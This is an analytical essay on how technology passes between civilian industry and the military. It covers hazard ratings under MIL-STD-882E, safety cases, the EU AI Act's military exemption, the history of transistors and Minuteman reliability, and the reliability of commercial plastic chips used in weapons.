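# How military adoption of civilian autonomy affects safety culture, testing, secrecy and publication

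## Safety culture and the exchange of technology between civilian industry and defence

Civilian industry and armed forces have adopted each other's technology for most of a century. Military programmes paid for satellite navigation, which manufacturers later built into phones. Armies now buy small drones, mobile robots and AI software that companies first developed for civilian customers. Each exchange gives engineers a new kind of customer, with different views on which accidents are acceptable, different tests and different reasons for secrecy. It is hard to establish whether this changes how the engineers work, because few researchers have measured safety habits in the same firm before and after it took on military work.

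Autonomy is a machine's ability to sense, decide and act on a task without step-by-step human control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and picks its own path has a modest degree of autonomy. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, the same camera drone can film a wedding or search for a trench. Spin-off is the flow of technology from military programmes to civilian use, as with satellite positioning in phones. Spin-on is the flow from civilian markets to military use, as when a soldier steers a bomb-disposal robot with a game-console controller. A commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) purchase is one in which the military buys a civilian product and uses it with little or no change.

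A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a field expect of each other, whether or not a rule requires it. For example, cooks call out when they carry a hot pan behind a colleague. Safety culture means the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on hazards, even when this causes delay or expense. A bus depot has a good safety culture if the manager backs a mechanic who holds back a bus over a soft brake pedal, even though the morning service runs late.

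The Pentagon adopted the idea of safety culture from civilian life. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) lists commitment from the chief executive, involvement of all employees and a questioning attitude among the signs of a positive safety culture. It refers programme managers to a checklist from an advisory committee on nuclear installations. Its examples of a missing safety culture are the Chernobyl reactor, the space shuttle Columbia and the Ford Pinto car. None of these was a weapon, so it would be a mistake to assume that civilian safety culture is sound and that defence work weakens it.

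The same four questions apply to any transfer of technology between civilian industry and defence: what happened to safety practice (what engineers did about hazards), to testing standards, to secrecy and to publication? A transfer can improve one and worsen another, as when a customer pays for twice as many tests but forbids anyone to publish the results.

Developmental and operational testing are easily confused. Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and check that a system meets its specification. For example, engineers might smear mud on a robot's camera at a proving ground to see whether the robot stops. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in service. Ordinary soldiers might run the robot for a week on a wet track. For major US systems, a Pentagon office independent of the buying programmes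 oversees operational testing.

Secrecy also has more than one legal source. A government can classify information, which legally restricts it to people cleared to see it. Export control laws restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, so an engineer may need a licence before sending even an unclassified design file abroad. Publication should be examined separately from these legal restrictions because firms also withhold results for commercial reasons. A company that publishes less after winning a defence contract may be doing so only because it has new competitors.

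### Four routes from customer to supplier

Military customers change their suppliers most visibly through contracts. The main American instrument for safety is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice *System Safety* (2012). If a contract cites it without naming specific tasks, only its definitions and general requirements bind the supplier. A buyer who wants a health hazard analysis or a separate report on safety verification has to ask for it. Even then, the supplier must keep a log of every identified hazard, the chosen fix, the evidence that the fix worked and the formal acceptance of any remaining risk, and must give the government access to it.

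To show that a military contract changed a supplier's safety habits, a researcher would want the dated contract clause and test records that changed only after it. If the clause requires a log, stronger evidence would be a similar log for the firm's civilian products, where no clause requires one. A supplier that keeps the log only for its military version has complied with the contract but may not have changed its habits.

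Secrecy rules can damage safety practice without making anyone careless. If a cleared team finds a fault in code that an uncleared team also maintains, the warning may never reach the uncleared team. Evidence of this kind of damage would be fault reports that stopped circulating, papers that a security review held back, or conference talks that ended when a contract began. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that classified funding and dual-use restrictions threaten the openness of AI research. They give the hypothetical example of a university laboratory that begins to operate under military classification rules and loses some freedom to publish and to work with foreigners. The example describes a plausible mechanism, but the position paper does not measure how often it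 operates.

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a reorganisation of weapons buying that makes one official, a "portfolio acquisition executive", accountable for each group of programmes (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Pentagon wants these executives to take calculated risks and deliver weapons sooner, according to the Air Force Times article *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*. On AI in particular, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China lets technologists lower safety thresholds that democratic institutions should set.

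An instruction to hurry is evidence of pressure, but not of an effect on safety. The "calculated" risks may be to budgets and schedules rather than risks of accidents. A test plan shortened after a delivery date moved, or a waiver justified by the deadline, would show an effect on safety. Funding can also improve safety, for example by paying for a test range that a start-up could not otherwise afford.

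The remaining route is the selection of firms and staff, which makes the evidence hardest to interpret. A selection effect is a difference that arises because the firms or people who choose defence work already differed from the rest. For example, six of ten drone makers might fly 100 hours of tests before each release, while the other four fly 20 and take military contracts because a customer who wants drones next month suits their faster pace. A survey would then find that defence suppliers test for 20 hours and the others for 100. A reader would probably conclude that military work had eroded testing, even though no firm had changed its practice. Selection can just as easily make the military look like a good influence, if firms with tidy records find defence paperwork easy and bid for more of it.

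Military work can also change a firm's safety culture by changing who works there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among their concerns that civilian researchers are recruited into military programmes, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. Suppose a firm signs a defence contract, its most cautious engineers resign over it, and a survey a year later finds less caution. The firm's culture has changed, although no engineer has changed their mind. To explain the change, a study would have to follow individual engineers as well as the firm, including those who left, because the ones who stayed may show no change.

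A study could separate the effect of defence work from differences that already existed between firms by following the same firms and people from before the contract, and comparing them with firms that bid for the same work and narrowly lost. Without a comparison of this kind, a pattern found among defence suppliers can't be attributed to defence work, because it may only reflect which firms became suppliers.

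### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

Military and civilian safety rules have different aims, and a supplier moving between the two sectors soon encounters the difference. MIL-STD-882E defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Acceptable risk is whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The mission comes first under the standard, which sets no fixed limit on deaths. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, which excludes harm to an enemy soldier whom the operator meant to hit. The definition plausibly covers an unmanned vehicle delivering a weapon to a target that is no longer hostile, one of the hazards in the 2007 guide.

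The E edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, dates from May 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the most current version. The Pentagon has looked for civilian replacements. According to slides for a National Defense Industrial Association conference (NDIA, 2023), reviewers identified 31 non-government standards to evaluate against ten essential elements, all of them required of a replacement. By 2024 a working group had counted 62 gaps in the existing text, and the plan presented to NDIA was for the Air Force to draft an F edition if the services approved.

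The core of the method is a matrix that sets each hazard's risk level from two ratings by engineers, a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to F. A means Frequent, B Probable, C Occasional, D Remote and E Improbable. F marks a hazard that no longer exists and so has no risk level. The table shows which probabilities produce each risk level at each severity.

| Worst result of the accident | High risk | Serious risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
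|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic (for example, a death) | A, B or C | D | E | none |
| 2, Critical (a permanent partial disability) | A or B | C | D or E | none |
| 3, Marginal (an injury that costs a day's work) | none | A or B | C, D or E | none |
| 4, Negligible (an injury that costs no work) | none | none | A or B | C, D or E |

In an invented example, an army buys a warehouse robot to carry supplies around a base. Mud covers its forward sensor and it runs into a person. The accident could kill, so its severity is Catastrophic. The engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that one robot does this during its life. In the example bands that accompany the standard, anything from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 is Occasional. Together, the two ratings give the code 1C, which is a High risk.

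The standard ranks remedies by effectiveness. Removing the hazard by design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For a hazard that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. Suppose the engineers add a self-check that stops the robot in 99 of every 100 cases when the sensor goes blind. The chance falls to 1 in 20,000, which is Remote, and the code becomes 1D, or Serious. To reach Medium the same way, they would have to cut the chance by more than another factor of 50. It might be cheaper to make the robot lighter and slower, so that the worst credible result is a permanently damaged foot. That injury is rated Critical, which makes the code 2D, or Medium.

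These categories are coarse. In the example bands, "Remote" covers probabilities from one in a million to just under one in a thousand. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, the bottom of the band implies about 0.001 expected deaths over the fleet's life and the top implies nearly one, yet both get the code 1D. Programmes must therefore document their numerical definitions, and an outsider who sees only the word "Serious" learns little about the size of the risk.

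The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) took over the systems engineering rules from the instruction that the 2012 standard cites. Under Pentagon policy, the programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive accepts High ones. The responsible official must accept the risk before anyone, including test crews, is exposed to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a user representative at the same level as that official must also concur.

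Under the Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the service redesignated all its programme executive officers as PAEs on 4 July 2026. The official in the middle office, who would sign off on the 1D robot, is therefore now one of the executives whom the Pentagon wants to move faster. That is a reason to watch what these executives approve, but there is no evidence yet that any of them sign off more freely.

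Autonomy makes risk harder to calculate because new software, unlike a pump, has no established failure rate. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers therefore set likelihood aside at first. They combine the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has over the function to determine how much analysis and testing the code needs. The same definitions apply to commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software, so engineers still have to analyse the hazards of a finished product they buy.

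### The bystander and the safety case

MIL-STD-882E requires hazard analysis to consider the public, but members of the public have no part in accepting the risk. Civilian rules for autonomous machines focus more on the public. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for writing one for a self-driving vehicle is UL 4600. UL Standards & Engagement announced the current, third edition in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL also includes light drones in the standard's scope.

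A developer who claims that a robotic vehicle stays safe when mud blocks a sensor has to provide a supporting argument, evidence and an account of the remaining risk. The argument has to explain how perception, braking and fallback behaviour respond and what timing they assume. The evidence can come from tests, simulation or field use. UL Standards & Engagement uses a blocked sensor and a pedestrian stepping unexpectedly into the road as example questions, and estimates that a fleet-scale system raises thousands more. It calls the standard technology-agnostic because the standard requires no particular design, so the developer has to justify the one it chose.

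Nearly 40 people vote on the content of UL 4600, among them carmakers, insurers, researchers, consumer advocates and government agencies. This gives bystanders something like a voice, which the Pentagon's chain of signatures does not. Conformity with UL 4600 does not guarantee safety. Its scope statement, in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Expert developers may assess their own safety case, with another assessor auditing its completeness, and they need not show its technical contents to the public, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A standard also binds no one until a law or contract invokes it. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to establish a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as ones without automated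 driving.

The civilian safety process may be little more open to outsiders than the military one. The two differ more clearly in who decides that the remaining risk is tolerable, and on whose behalf. Engineers already transfer methods between the two sectors. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) shows how to apply a civilian car-safety standard to military vehicles, on the ground that MIL-STD-882 does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, and vice versa.

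### Military systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2 Scope*), whether by a ministry or a private company. Recital 24, part of the law's explanatory preamble, justifies this exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

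The recital also covers mixed cases, which matter most for spin-on and spin-off. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the armed forces' own use of the system falls outside it. The Act also doesn't apply when an army uses a civilian product for defence, with or without modification. But anyone who uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, must make sure that it complies.

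A supplier therefore keeps its civilian duties when it adds a defence customer. It could avoid them for a separate version sold only to armed forces, which gives firms some reason to split their product lines, though evidence is needed to show whether they do. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it changed other parts of Article 2 but not the military exclusion. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so most of them do not yet apply even to a dual-use firm's civilian products.

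## Transistors and integrated circuits: a military customer that spread knowledge

The transistor began as a civilian project. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, expected long-distance traffic to outgrow its relays and repeaters, so its research arm, Bell Labs, looked for a substitute. In late 1947 its researchers built the first transistor, a small semiconductor device that amplifies or switches an electric current. The armed forces became a leading early customer for transistors and then for integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. They had also funded some of the earlier research. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes how wartime research on radar and electronics explored the properties of germanium, and how the Army Signal Corps funded a rival group at Purdue University after the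 war.

Bell Labs had no direct defence funding for its transistor work, but its managers still feared that the military would classify the invention and restrict its civilian use, since the government could place secrecy orders on private inventions. In June 1948 the team privately demonstrated the transistor to senior military researchers, partly to find out whether they would insist on classification. They did not. Afterwards William Shockley of Bell Labs asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps whether Purdue had already found the same effect and the military had stamped it top secret. Zahl said no, though Purdue was probably only six months behind. Shockley evidently thought the military could classify a rival's discovery without anyone at Bell Labs hearing of it.

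The armed forces were open about early computers too. In autumn 1945 staff at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed to declassify the workings of ENIAC, the Army's first electronic computer, as soon as it ran successfully. Mowery attributes this openness to a concern that computers would need a large industrial and research base, and contrasts it with the attitude of the British and Soviet militaries. The same reasoning may explain why nobody classified the transistor, though the evidence for it is about computers.

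### Symposia, patents and second sources

In September 1951 Bell Labs held a transistor symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists. The armed forces distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. A second symposium, in 1952, taught production techniques to firms that had paid a $25,000 licensing fee, and produced two thick volumes that Bell Labs staff called "the Bible". The volumes soon became outdated. Holbrook and colleagues, cited by Mowery, note that the 1952 meeting covered the point-contact transistor, which Shockley's junction transistor soon replaced.

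AT&T had its own reasons to share. The Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and high prices for transistors or patent licences would have drawn attention to its market power. The suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that led AT&T to license its semiconductor patents to any applicant at nominal rates, in return for access to the applicant's patents. The company also expected to gain from other firms' improvements. Ran (2007), in *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises*, quotes an AT&T vice president: "It was to our interest to spread it around."

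The Justice Department brought its antitrust suit against AT&T after the armed forces had chosen not to classify the transistor, so the suit can't explain that choice. The armed forces also paid for the 3,000 copies, although AT&T had little reason to object while it faced the suit. Antitrust law had much more to do with the cheap licences, because AT&T could have charged heavily for patents even on an unclassified device. Both the military's choice and the cheap licences helped the technology spread, since AT&T could not have licensed a classified device to all comers and high patent fees would have slowed adoption.

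Military buyers also spread knowledge independently of the antitrust suit, as a by-product of securing their supply of chips. They worried that a production problem at one chip maker, or its exit from the business, would delay a whole weapon, so they required each supplier to develop a "second source", another American firm that could make an electronically and functionally identical part. This required rivals to exchange designs and a good deal of process knowledge. Second-sourcing therefore taught firms how to make a chip, whereas a patent licence only gives them permission to make it.

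The armed forces were more open to new firms as buyers than as sponsors of research. Mowery and Ran report that in 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research and development contracts for semiconductors but made 69% of the industry's sales to the military. Under the second-source rule, a new firm that won an order also had to teach a competitor how to make the product.

Defence work also restricted the spread of technology from other Silicon Valley companies. Lockheed's missile and space division built reconnaissance satellites, but when it tried to sell remote-sensing systems for geology and forestry, the Pentagon and the Department of Commerce refused it a licence to commercialise the technology (Heinrich 2002, *Cold War Armory*). Commercial competition could reduce openness too. In the 1970s, chip makers competing for the civilian memory-chip market came to depend on proprietary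 manufacturing methods, and Heinrich finds that this cut their once vital ties with university research centres. The military share of sales was falling at the time, so defence secrecy is a poor explanation for that loss of openness.

### What Minuteman required of suppliers

Minuteman was a solid-fuel nuclear missile kept in an underground silo, ready to launch at the first sign of attack. Components such as its gyroscopes needed hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to run continuously, perhaps for years. Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that directed the resulting reliability programme, wanted parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones (*Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program*, Electronic Design, 2000, reprinting a report from September 1960).

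Some invented figures show why the target was so high. Suppose a computer has 9,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and any failure stops the machine. If failures are independent, the chance that every part survives is 0.9999 to the power of 9,000, or about 41%. With parts 100 times as reliable, the chance rises to about 99%.

Another remedy is to use fewer parts. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) describes two equivalent computers that Texas Instruments built under Air Force sponsorship, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. If each chip failed no more often than one of the original parts in the example, the second computer would have about a 94% chance of surviving.

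Autonetics planned to station its own specialists in every component maker's plant to watch the procedures. It gave each component a serial number and kept records of its manufacturing history, which required a massive amount of paperwork. An engineer investigating a failed part could use these records to look for others with the same history and check them before they failed too.

These habits of noticing and recording defects resemble a safety culture. But their purpose was to ensure that a missile would work when ordered to launch, so they are weak evidence of how the same engineers treated danger to people.

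The clearest effect on a supplier was at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Palo Alto start-up whose transistor Autonetics had chosen for Minuteman's guidance computer. In late 1958, according to the Computer History Museum (2017), Autonetics reported that tiny particles from the transistor's metal can could short-circuit its exposed junctions. Fairchild managers joined the production line to help give every device a "pencil tap test", which detected loose flakes before shipment but did not fix the weakness in the design.

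Jean Hoerni, a physicist and co-founder of Fairchild, solved the problem permanently. Engineers normally stripped the oxide layer from the silicon late in production because they feared it held contaminants. Hoerni left it in place to cover the junctions, and demonstrated a working "planar" transistor in March 1959. The method also let engineers build all the components of a circuit from one side of a wafer. The historian Christophe Lécuyer, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, calls the method "the most important innovation in the history of the semiconductor industry".

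Hoerni wrote down the idea for the planar process in December 1957, about a year before the complaint, so it would be wrong to call the process a military invention. But the complaint gave Fairchild an urgent reason to try the idea, and according to Heinrich, profits from Minuteman contracts paid for its development. Autonetics launched the wider reliability programme only in late 1959, after Hoerni's demonstration, so that programme can't have produced the planar transistor.

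Lécuyer found, according to Heinrich, that Fairchild vastly improved its manufacturing processes to meet Minuteman's quality requirements. When the company entered civilian markets in the 1960s, its commitment to reliability helped it compete with more established firms such as Texas Instruments. This comes close to showing that military work changed the company's habits, because the improvement extended to products that no military contract covered.

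### A common test standard for chips

By the late 1960s the services and NASA each had specifications with their own versions of similar tests. The Department of Defense and NASA gathered these methods into MIL-STD-883, dated 1 May 1968 and catalogued as the U.S. Air Force's *Test Methods and Procedures for Microelectronics* (1968), because they wanted uniform methods that would save equipment, labour and laboratory space. Minuteman can therefore have been only one of several influences on the standard. NASA had its own interest in screening. The aircraft maker Grumman studied how semiconductor parts fail for NASA, then used the results to choose tests that would catch parts likely to fail.

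MIL-STD-883 covers environmental, mechanical and electrical tests. An Air Force notice of 20 May 1968 added procedures for screening parts, accepting production lots and analysing failures. The standard distinguishes a failure's mode, the requirement the part failed to meet, from its mechanism, the defect or physical process that caused it. In Fairchild's case, the mode might have been excessive current and the mechanism a metal flake lying across a junction. Knowing the mechanism allows engineers to redesign the transistor rather than just reject the faulty one.

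The standard also had strict reporting rules. Testers had to report how many devices were in each lot and how many failed, by observed mode. They could add failure rates calculated from tests at higher temperatures, but could not substitute them for the actual results. The standard acknowledges the limits of laboratory work and states that the only true test is service under the same conditions. Military buyers kept using it long after the Pentagon retreated from military specifications in 1994, and GlobalSpec lists a version from September 2019.

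Chip makers drew similar lessons from the space programme. *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws*, an article on the parts for the Apollo 11 moon mission, lists the steps they found important. They inspected the inside of each part before sealing it, and ran every part before delivery so that weak ones would fail at the factory, a process called burn-in. They also motivated their employees and set up separate high-reliability facilities. This separation is a reason to doubt that better practice spread automatically, because civilian chips made elsewhere might not have benefited.

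### Military demand and commercial volume

Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* partly credits wise Department of Defense policy for the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits. The claim about their birth is weak. At Texas Instruments, the Army was funding a different approach, which stacked thin ceramic wafers into modules. Jack Kilby thought this approach was a dead end and devised an integrated circuit instead, in 1958, with little military funding. Robert Noyce, who developed Fairchild's version, said military money never exceeded 4% of the company's research budget.

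The claim about growth is much stronger, because the government bought every integrated circuit shipped in the United States in 1962. The shipments and shares in the table come from Mowery. The last column is the product of the two and is not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
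| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 |

Government purchases of chips grew about sixtyfold between 1962 and 1974, but their share of the market fell to a fifth because civilian demand grew faster. Early government orders helped civilian demand grow by making chips cheaper. Tilton, an economist whose 1971 figures Mowery uses, found that the production cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30% each time cumulative output doubled.

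| Doublings | Chips made so far | Cost per chip, falling 20% each time | Cost per chip, falling 30% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80 | $70 |
| 5 | 32,000 | $33 | $17 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | $11 | $3 |

The first five doublings require only 31,000 more chips, compared with 992,000 for the last five. At the slower rate, the first five account for $67 of the $89 fall in price. Fairly small orders from a military customer willing to pay $100 a chip can therefore bring about most of that fall. The remaining doublings need a much larger market, which in the 1970s meant makers of computers, industrial equipment and consumer goods.

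The learning curve describes how the cost of making chips falls as a factory produces more of them, whether the buyer is a calculator company or the Air Force. It is harder to tell whether military demand also improved the *quality* of civilian chips. The timing suggests that it drove early improvements in integrated circuits, which had no commercial sales in 1962. The case is less clear for transistors. Military programmes took almost half of the semiconductor industry's output in the 1950s, so the large civilian market could also have given manufacturers a reason to make better parts.

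Producing in volume can improve quality, whoever is buying. A manufacturer named Stelzer, quoted in *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws*, considered a smoothly running process the key to reliability and said "You must have constant production". Military orders may have helped partly by keeping production lines running, but they could also draw expertise away from civilian work. Bolton (2009), in *Parts Control*, recalls that the computer maker UNIVAC moved component engineers from its central group to full-time work on Minuteman III during development and early production.

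By the 1970s military chips tolerated more heat and vibration than commercial ones but often performed worse. Intel released its 8086 microprocessor to civilian customers in June 1978 and the military version two years later, partly because military standards took so long to develop. In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to develop fast military chips, budgeted at just over $200 million over six years. The programme lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives.

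Competition in civilian markets could also enforce quality on its own. American firms made 90% of the world's dynamic memory chips in 1975. Japanese firms then took the lead with better quality and lower prices, despite whatever American manufacturers had learned from Minuteman, and by 1986 the American share of the market for standard memory chips was 5%.

Fairchild's success may also involve a selection effect. It won its first order, for transistors for a bomber's computer, after other manufacturers had failed to meet the specification, so it was probably already a better manufacturer than they were before Minuteman. Ran looked for quantitative evidence on whether defence suppliers later did better than comparable firms, and found little or none. Defect rates for Fairchild's civilian transistors from before and after the Minuteman contract would help show whether the contract improved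 their quality. On present evidence, military demand probably improved civilian quality at Fairchild around 1960, but the case that it caused the industry's later gains is much weaker.

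## Commercial chips in weapons after 1994

By the 1990s chip makers no longer depended on military orders, and the Pentagon was paying high prices for parts that only it wanted. On 29 June 1994 William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, told the armed services to stop relying on military specifications, which set out how a supplier must make or test a product. His memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), made it much easier for contractors to build weapons from chips designed for offices, homes and cars.

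### Perry's order of preference

For new systems, major modifications and upgrades, a programme manager first had to try a performance specification, which describes the result the buyer wants and how to verify it but leaves the method to the supplier. It might require a chip to work at −40°C after ten years in a warehouse, without saying what the package must be made of. If a performance specification wasn't feasible, the manager had to use a non-government standard, such as one from an industry association.

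A programme could use military specifications only as a last resort and with a waiver, normally from the official who decided whether it could enter its next stage. One waiver could cover a whole class of items for up to two years. Repeat orders for items already in the inventory needed no waiver. The Navy's director of nuclear propulsion kept control of the standards for reactors.

The memorandum also turned military standards on management and manufacturing into guidance. It directed the services to reduce government oversight by replacing some testing and inspection with process controls and non-government standards. Process control means monitoring each manufacturing step to reduce defects, rather than checking the finished product for them.

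Perry gave cost and access to new technology as his reasons. He said in Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) that the Pentagon could not afford "a separate defense industrial sector", and the article put the expected savings at close to $1 billion a year. The Pentagon had already been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with modest success, according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a review by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

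The military's shrinking share of the chip market, which the memorandum does not mention, made the old approach harder to sustain. Gentsch, Peterson and Webster (1996) estimate in *Government-Imposed Barriers to the Use of Commercial Integrated Circuits in Military Systems* that this share fell from 23% of the US market in 1985 to 8% in 1994. They count chips inside equipment the Pentagon bought, which may be why their 1985 figure is higher than Mowery's 10% for 1978.

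The Pentagon was also a difficult customer. It used more than 12,000 types of chip, while the commercial industries in one survey generally used fewer than 300 each. A major weapon took 10 to 20 years to develop and a new chip took 18 to 36 months, so designers who chose a chip early often ended up with an obsolete one. Waiting could also save money, because the average inflation-adjusted price of the more powerful microprocessors fell from $33.83 to $4.34 between 1987 and 1992.

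### How moisture, heat and storage damage chips

Military chips traditionally came in hermetically sealed packages of ceramic, metal or glass, which keep moisture out. Commercial manufacturers usually mould epoxy plastic directly around the chip. Plastic packages are cheaper, lighter and better at surviving knocks, but they absorb water from the air.

Casasnovas and White (1997), in *Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications*, explain that water corrodes a chip only when two different metals are in contact and mobile ions, such as chlorine from salt or a fingerprint, are present. Most plastic chips have the two metals, because a gold wire meets an aluminium pad. Manufacturers therefore addressed the other conditions by covering most of the chip's surface with a protective layer, making the plastic far purer and adding substances that trap stray ions.

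These traps eventually fill up. In a University of Maryland experiment, researchers placed a slice of epoxy about 0.8 mm thick between distilled water and salt water at 85°C. No salt crossed for several days, but at the two highest concentrations the traps were full after about 18 days. Moor, Casasnovas and Purwin point out in *The Case for Plastic-Encapsulated Microcircuits in Spaceflight Applications* that one memory chip had only about 0.15 mm of plastic above its wires, but they expect much slower diffusion in normal use, where far less water is available.

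Moisture can also damage a chip during assembly. The heat of soldering turns absorbed water to steam, which may crack the package with an audible pop. Engineers call this "popcorning" and prevent it by baking the parts dry first. Repeated heating and cooling can separate the plastic from the metal frame, because the two expand at different rates. This separation, called delamination, may let in more moisture.

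Even in dry air, a circuit that works at room temperature may fail when it is very hot or cold. According to a military handbook that Gentsch and colleagues cite, office equipment needs to work from 0 to 70°C, ground radar from −40 to 85°C, and equipment in a cockpit or tactical missile from −55 to 125°C.

Military buyers worry more about long storage than most civilian buyers do. A missile may sit unpowered for years and then have to work the first time. Even the Navy's F/A-18 fighter flew for only about 39 hours a month, roughly 5% of the time. No single test covers all these hazards, so engineers combine several.

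| Test | Procedure | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in | Run every chip hot before use | Weak chips that would fail early |
| Electrical test at extremes | Measure performance at the lowest and highest temperatures | Circuits that work only near room temperature |
| X-ray | Look through the package | Crossed wires, voids and badly attached chips |
| Acoustic microscopy | Scan the package with sound | Delamination |
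| Humidity test | Keep samples in hot, damp air | Corrosion and poor protection from moisture |
| Temperature cycling | Heat and cool samples repeatedly | Cracks and broken joints |
| Destructive analysis | Remove the plastic and inspect the chip | Corrosion and weak wire bonds |

### The 92 stored chips

In June 1995 the Navy's F/A-18 office asked a team from government, industry and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to assess the risks of plastic chips. APL then examined 92 commercial parts from at least 11 manufacturers. The parts averaged about 16 years old, and the oldest had been in storage for 28 years. They had never been installed on a circuit board, and no one could reconstruct their storage conditions.

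Casasnovas and White report that destructive analysis found corrosion in only two parts, both 28 years old. Six more parts failed this analysis for other reasons, mostly manufacturing flaws. Acoustic microscopy found some delamination in 84 of the 92 parts. Because most parts had delamination whatever their age, Casasnovas and White doubted that acoustic microscopy was useful for screening.

The electrical results were less reassuring. Of the 70 parts that APL could test, 53 passed at room temperature and 17 failed. The authors discount the failures because nobody knew whether those parts had worked when new, and because nine of them had a manufacturing fault that left wires crossed or nearly touching. That fault does not explain the other eight failures.

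The paper's conclusion that long-term storage "is not a risk" for plastic chips in naval aviation goes further than its evidence. The two corroded parts were 2% of the sample, but the sample included chips only a few years old, so the rate among the oldest was higher. None of the parts had been soldered, and they may never have been exposed to the salty air of an aircraft carrier. The paper also assumes that newer chips would do at least as well because manufacturing had improved, which is plausible, but no new chips were aged to check. The study is good evidence that plastic chips do not routinely corrode in ordinary storage, but it is weak evidence about any particular weapon.

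APL wanted to use plastic chips in its own spacecraft, though it did not sell chips. The Army Missile Command, which had to store missiles for years, remained hesitant about them.

### Evidence from chip makers

Chip makers had a commercial interest in whether weapons used commercial chips. In *Commercial Plastic Microcircuits*, Biddle argues for buying military-qualified parts. He managed quality for the Texas Instruments division that sold them. National Semiconductor also stood to gain or lose from the results of a Pentagon test programme for which it was the prime contractor. The programme tested two types of chip in three plastic package styles and eight moulding compounds, with ceramic packages for comparison.

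Biddle misreports the APL study, giving the electrical failures as 17 of 53 devices tested, or 32%. In APL's own paper, 53 is the number that passed, so the failure rate was 24%. He does include results that favour plastic. In a 1996 storage study, all 274 plastic chips passed their functional tests, while some ceramic ones had chipped or cracked. At the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, 13 of 686 plastic chips, about 2%, fell outside their electrical limits at military temperatures.

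His most useful evidence shows how much suppliers differ. Texas Instruments tested simple logic chips from six manufacturers, whose failure rates in temperature cycling ranged from 0.04% to 27%. The average performance of "plastic chips" tells a buyer little. The brand, the package and even the factory matter, and a manufacturer may change any of them without asking a military customer.

Biddle also disputes the claim that commercial chips have lower failure rates. Manufacturers state these rates as failures per billion hours of operation, and commercial makers tested many more chips, which could let them publish lower rates even if their chips were no more reliable. Suppose a maker runs 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours each and none fails. If the true rate per hour is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in a million hours is e^(−1,000,000*r*). The usual 60% confidence limit is the rate at which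 this chance falls to 40%, or about 916 failures per billion hours. If the maker runs 100,000 chips for the same time and none fails, the limit is about 9, a hundred times lower.

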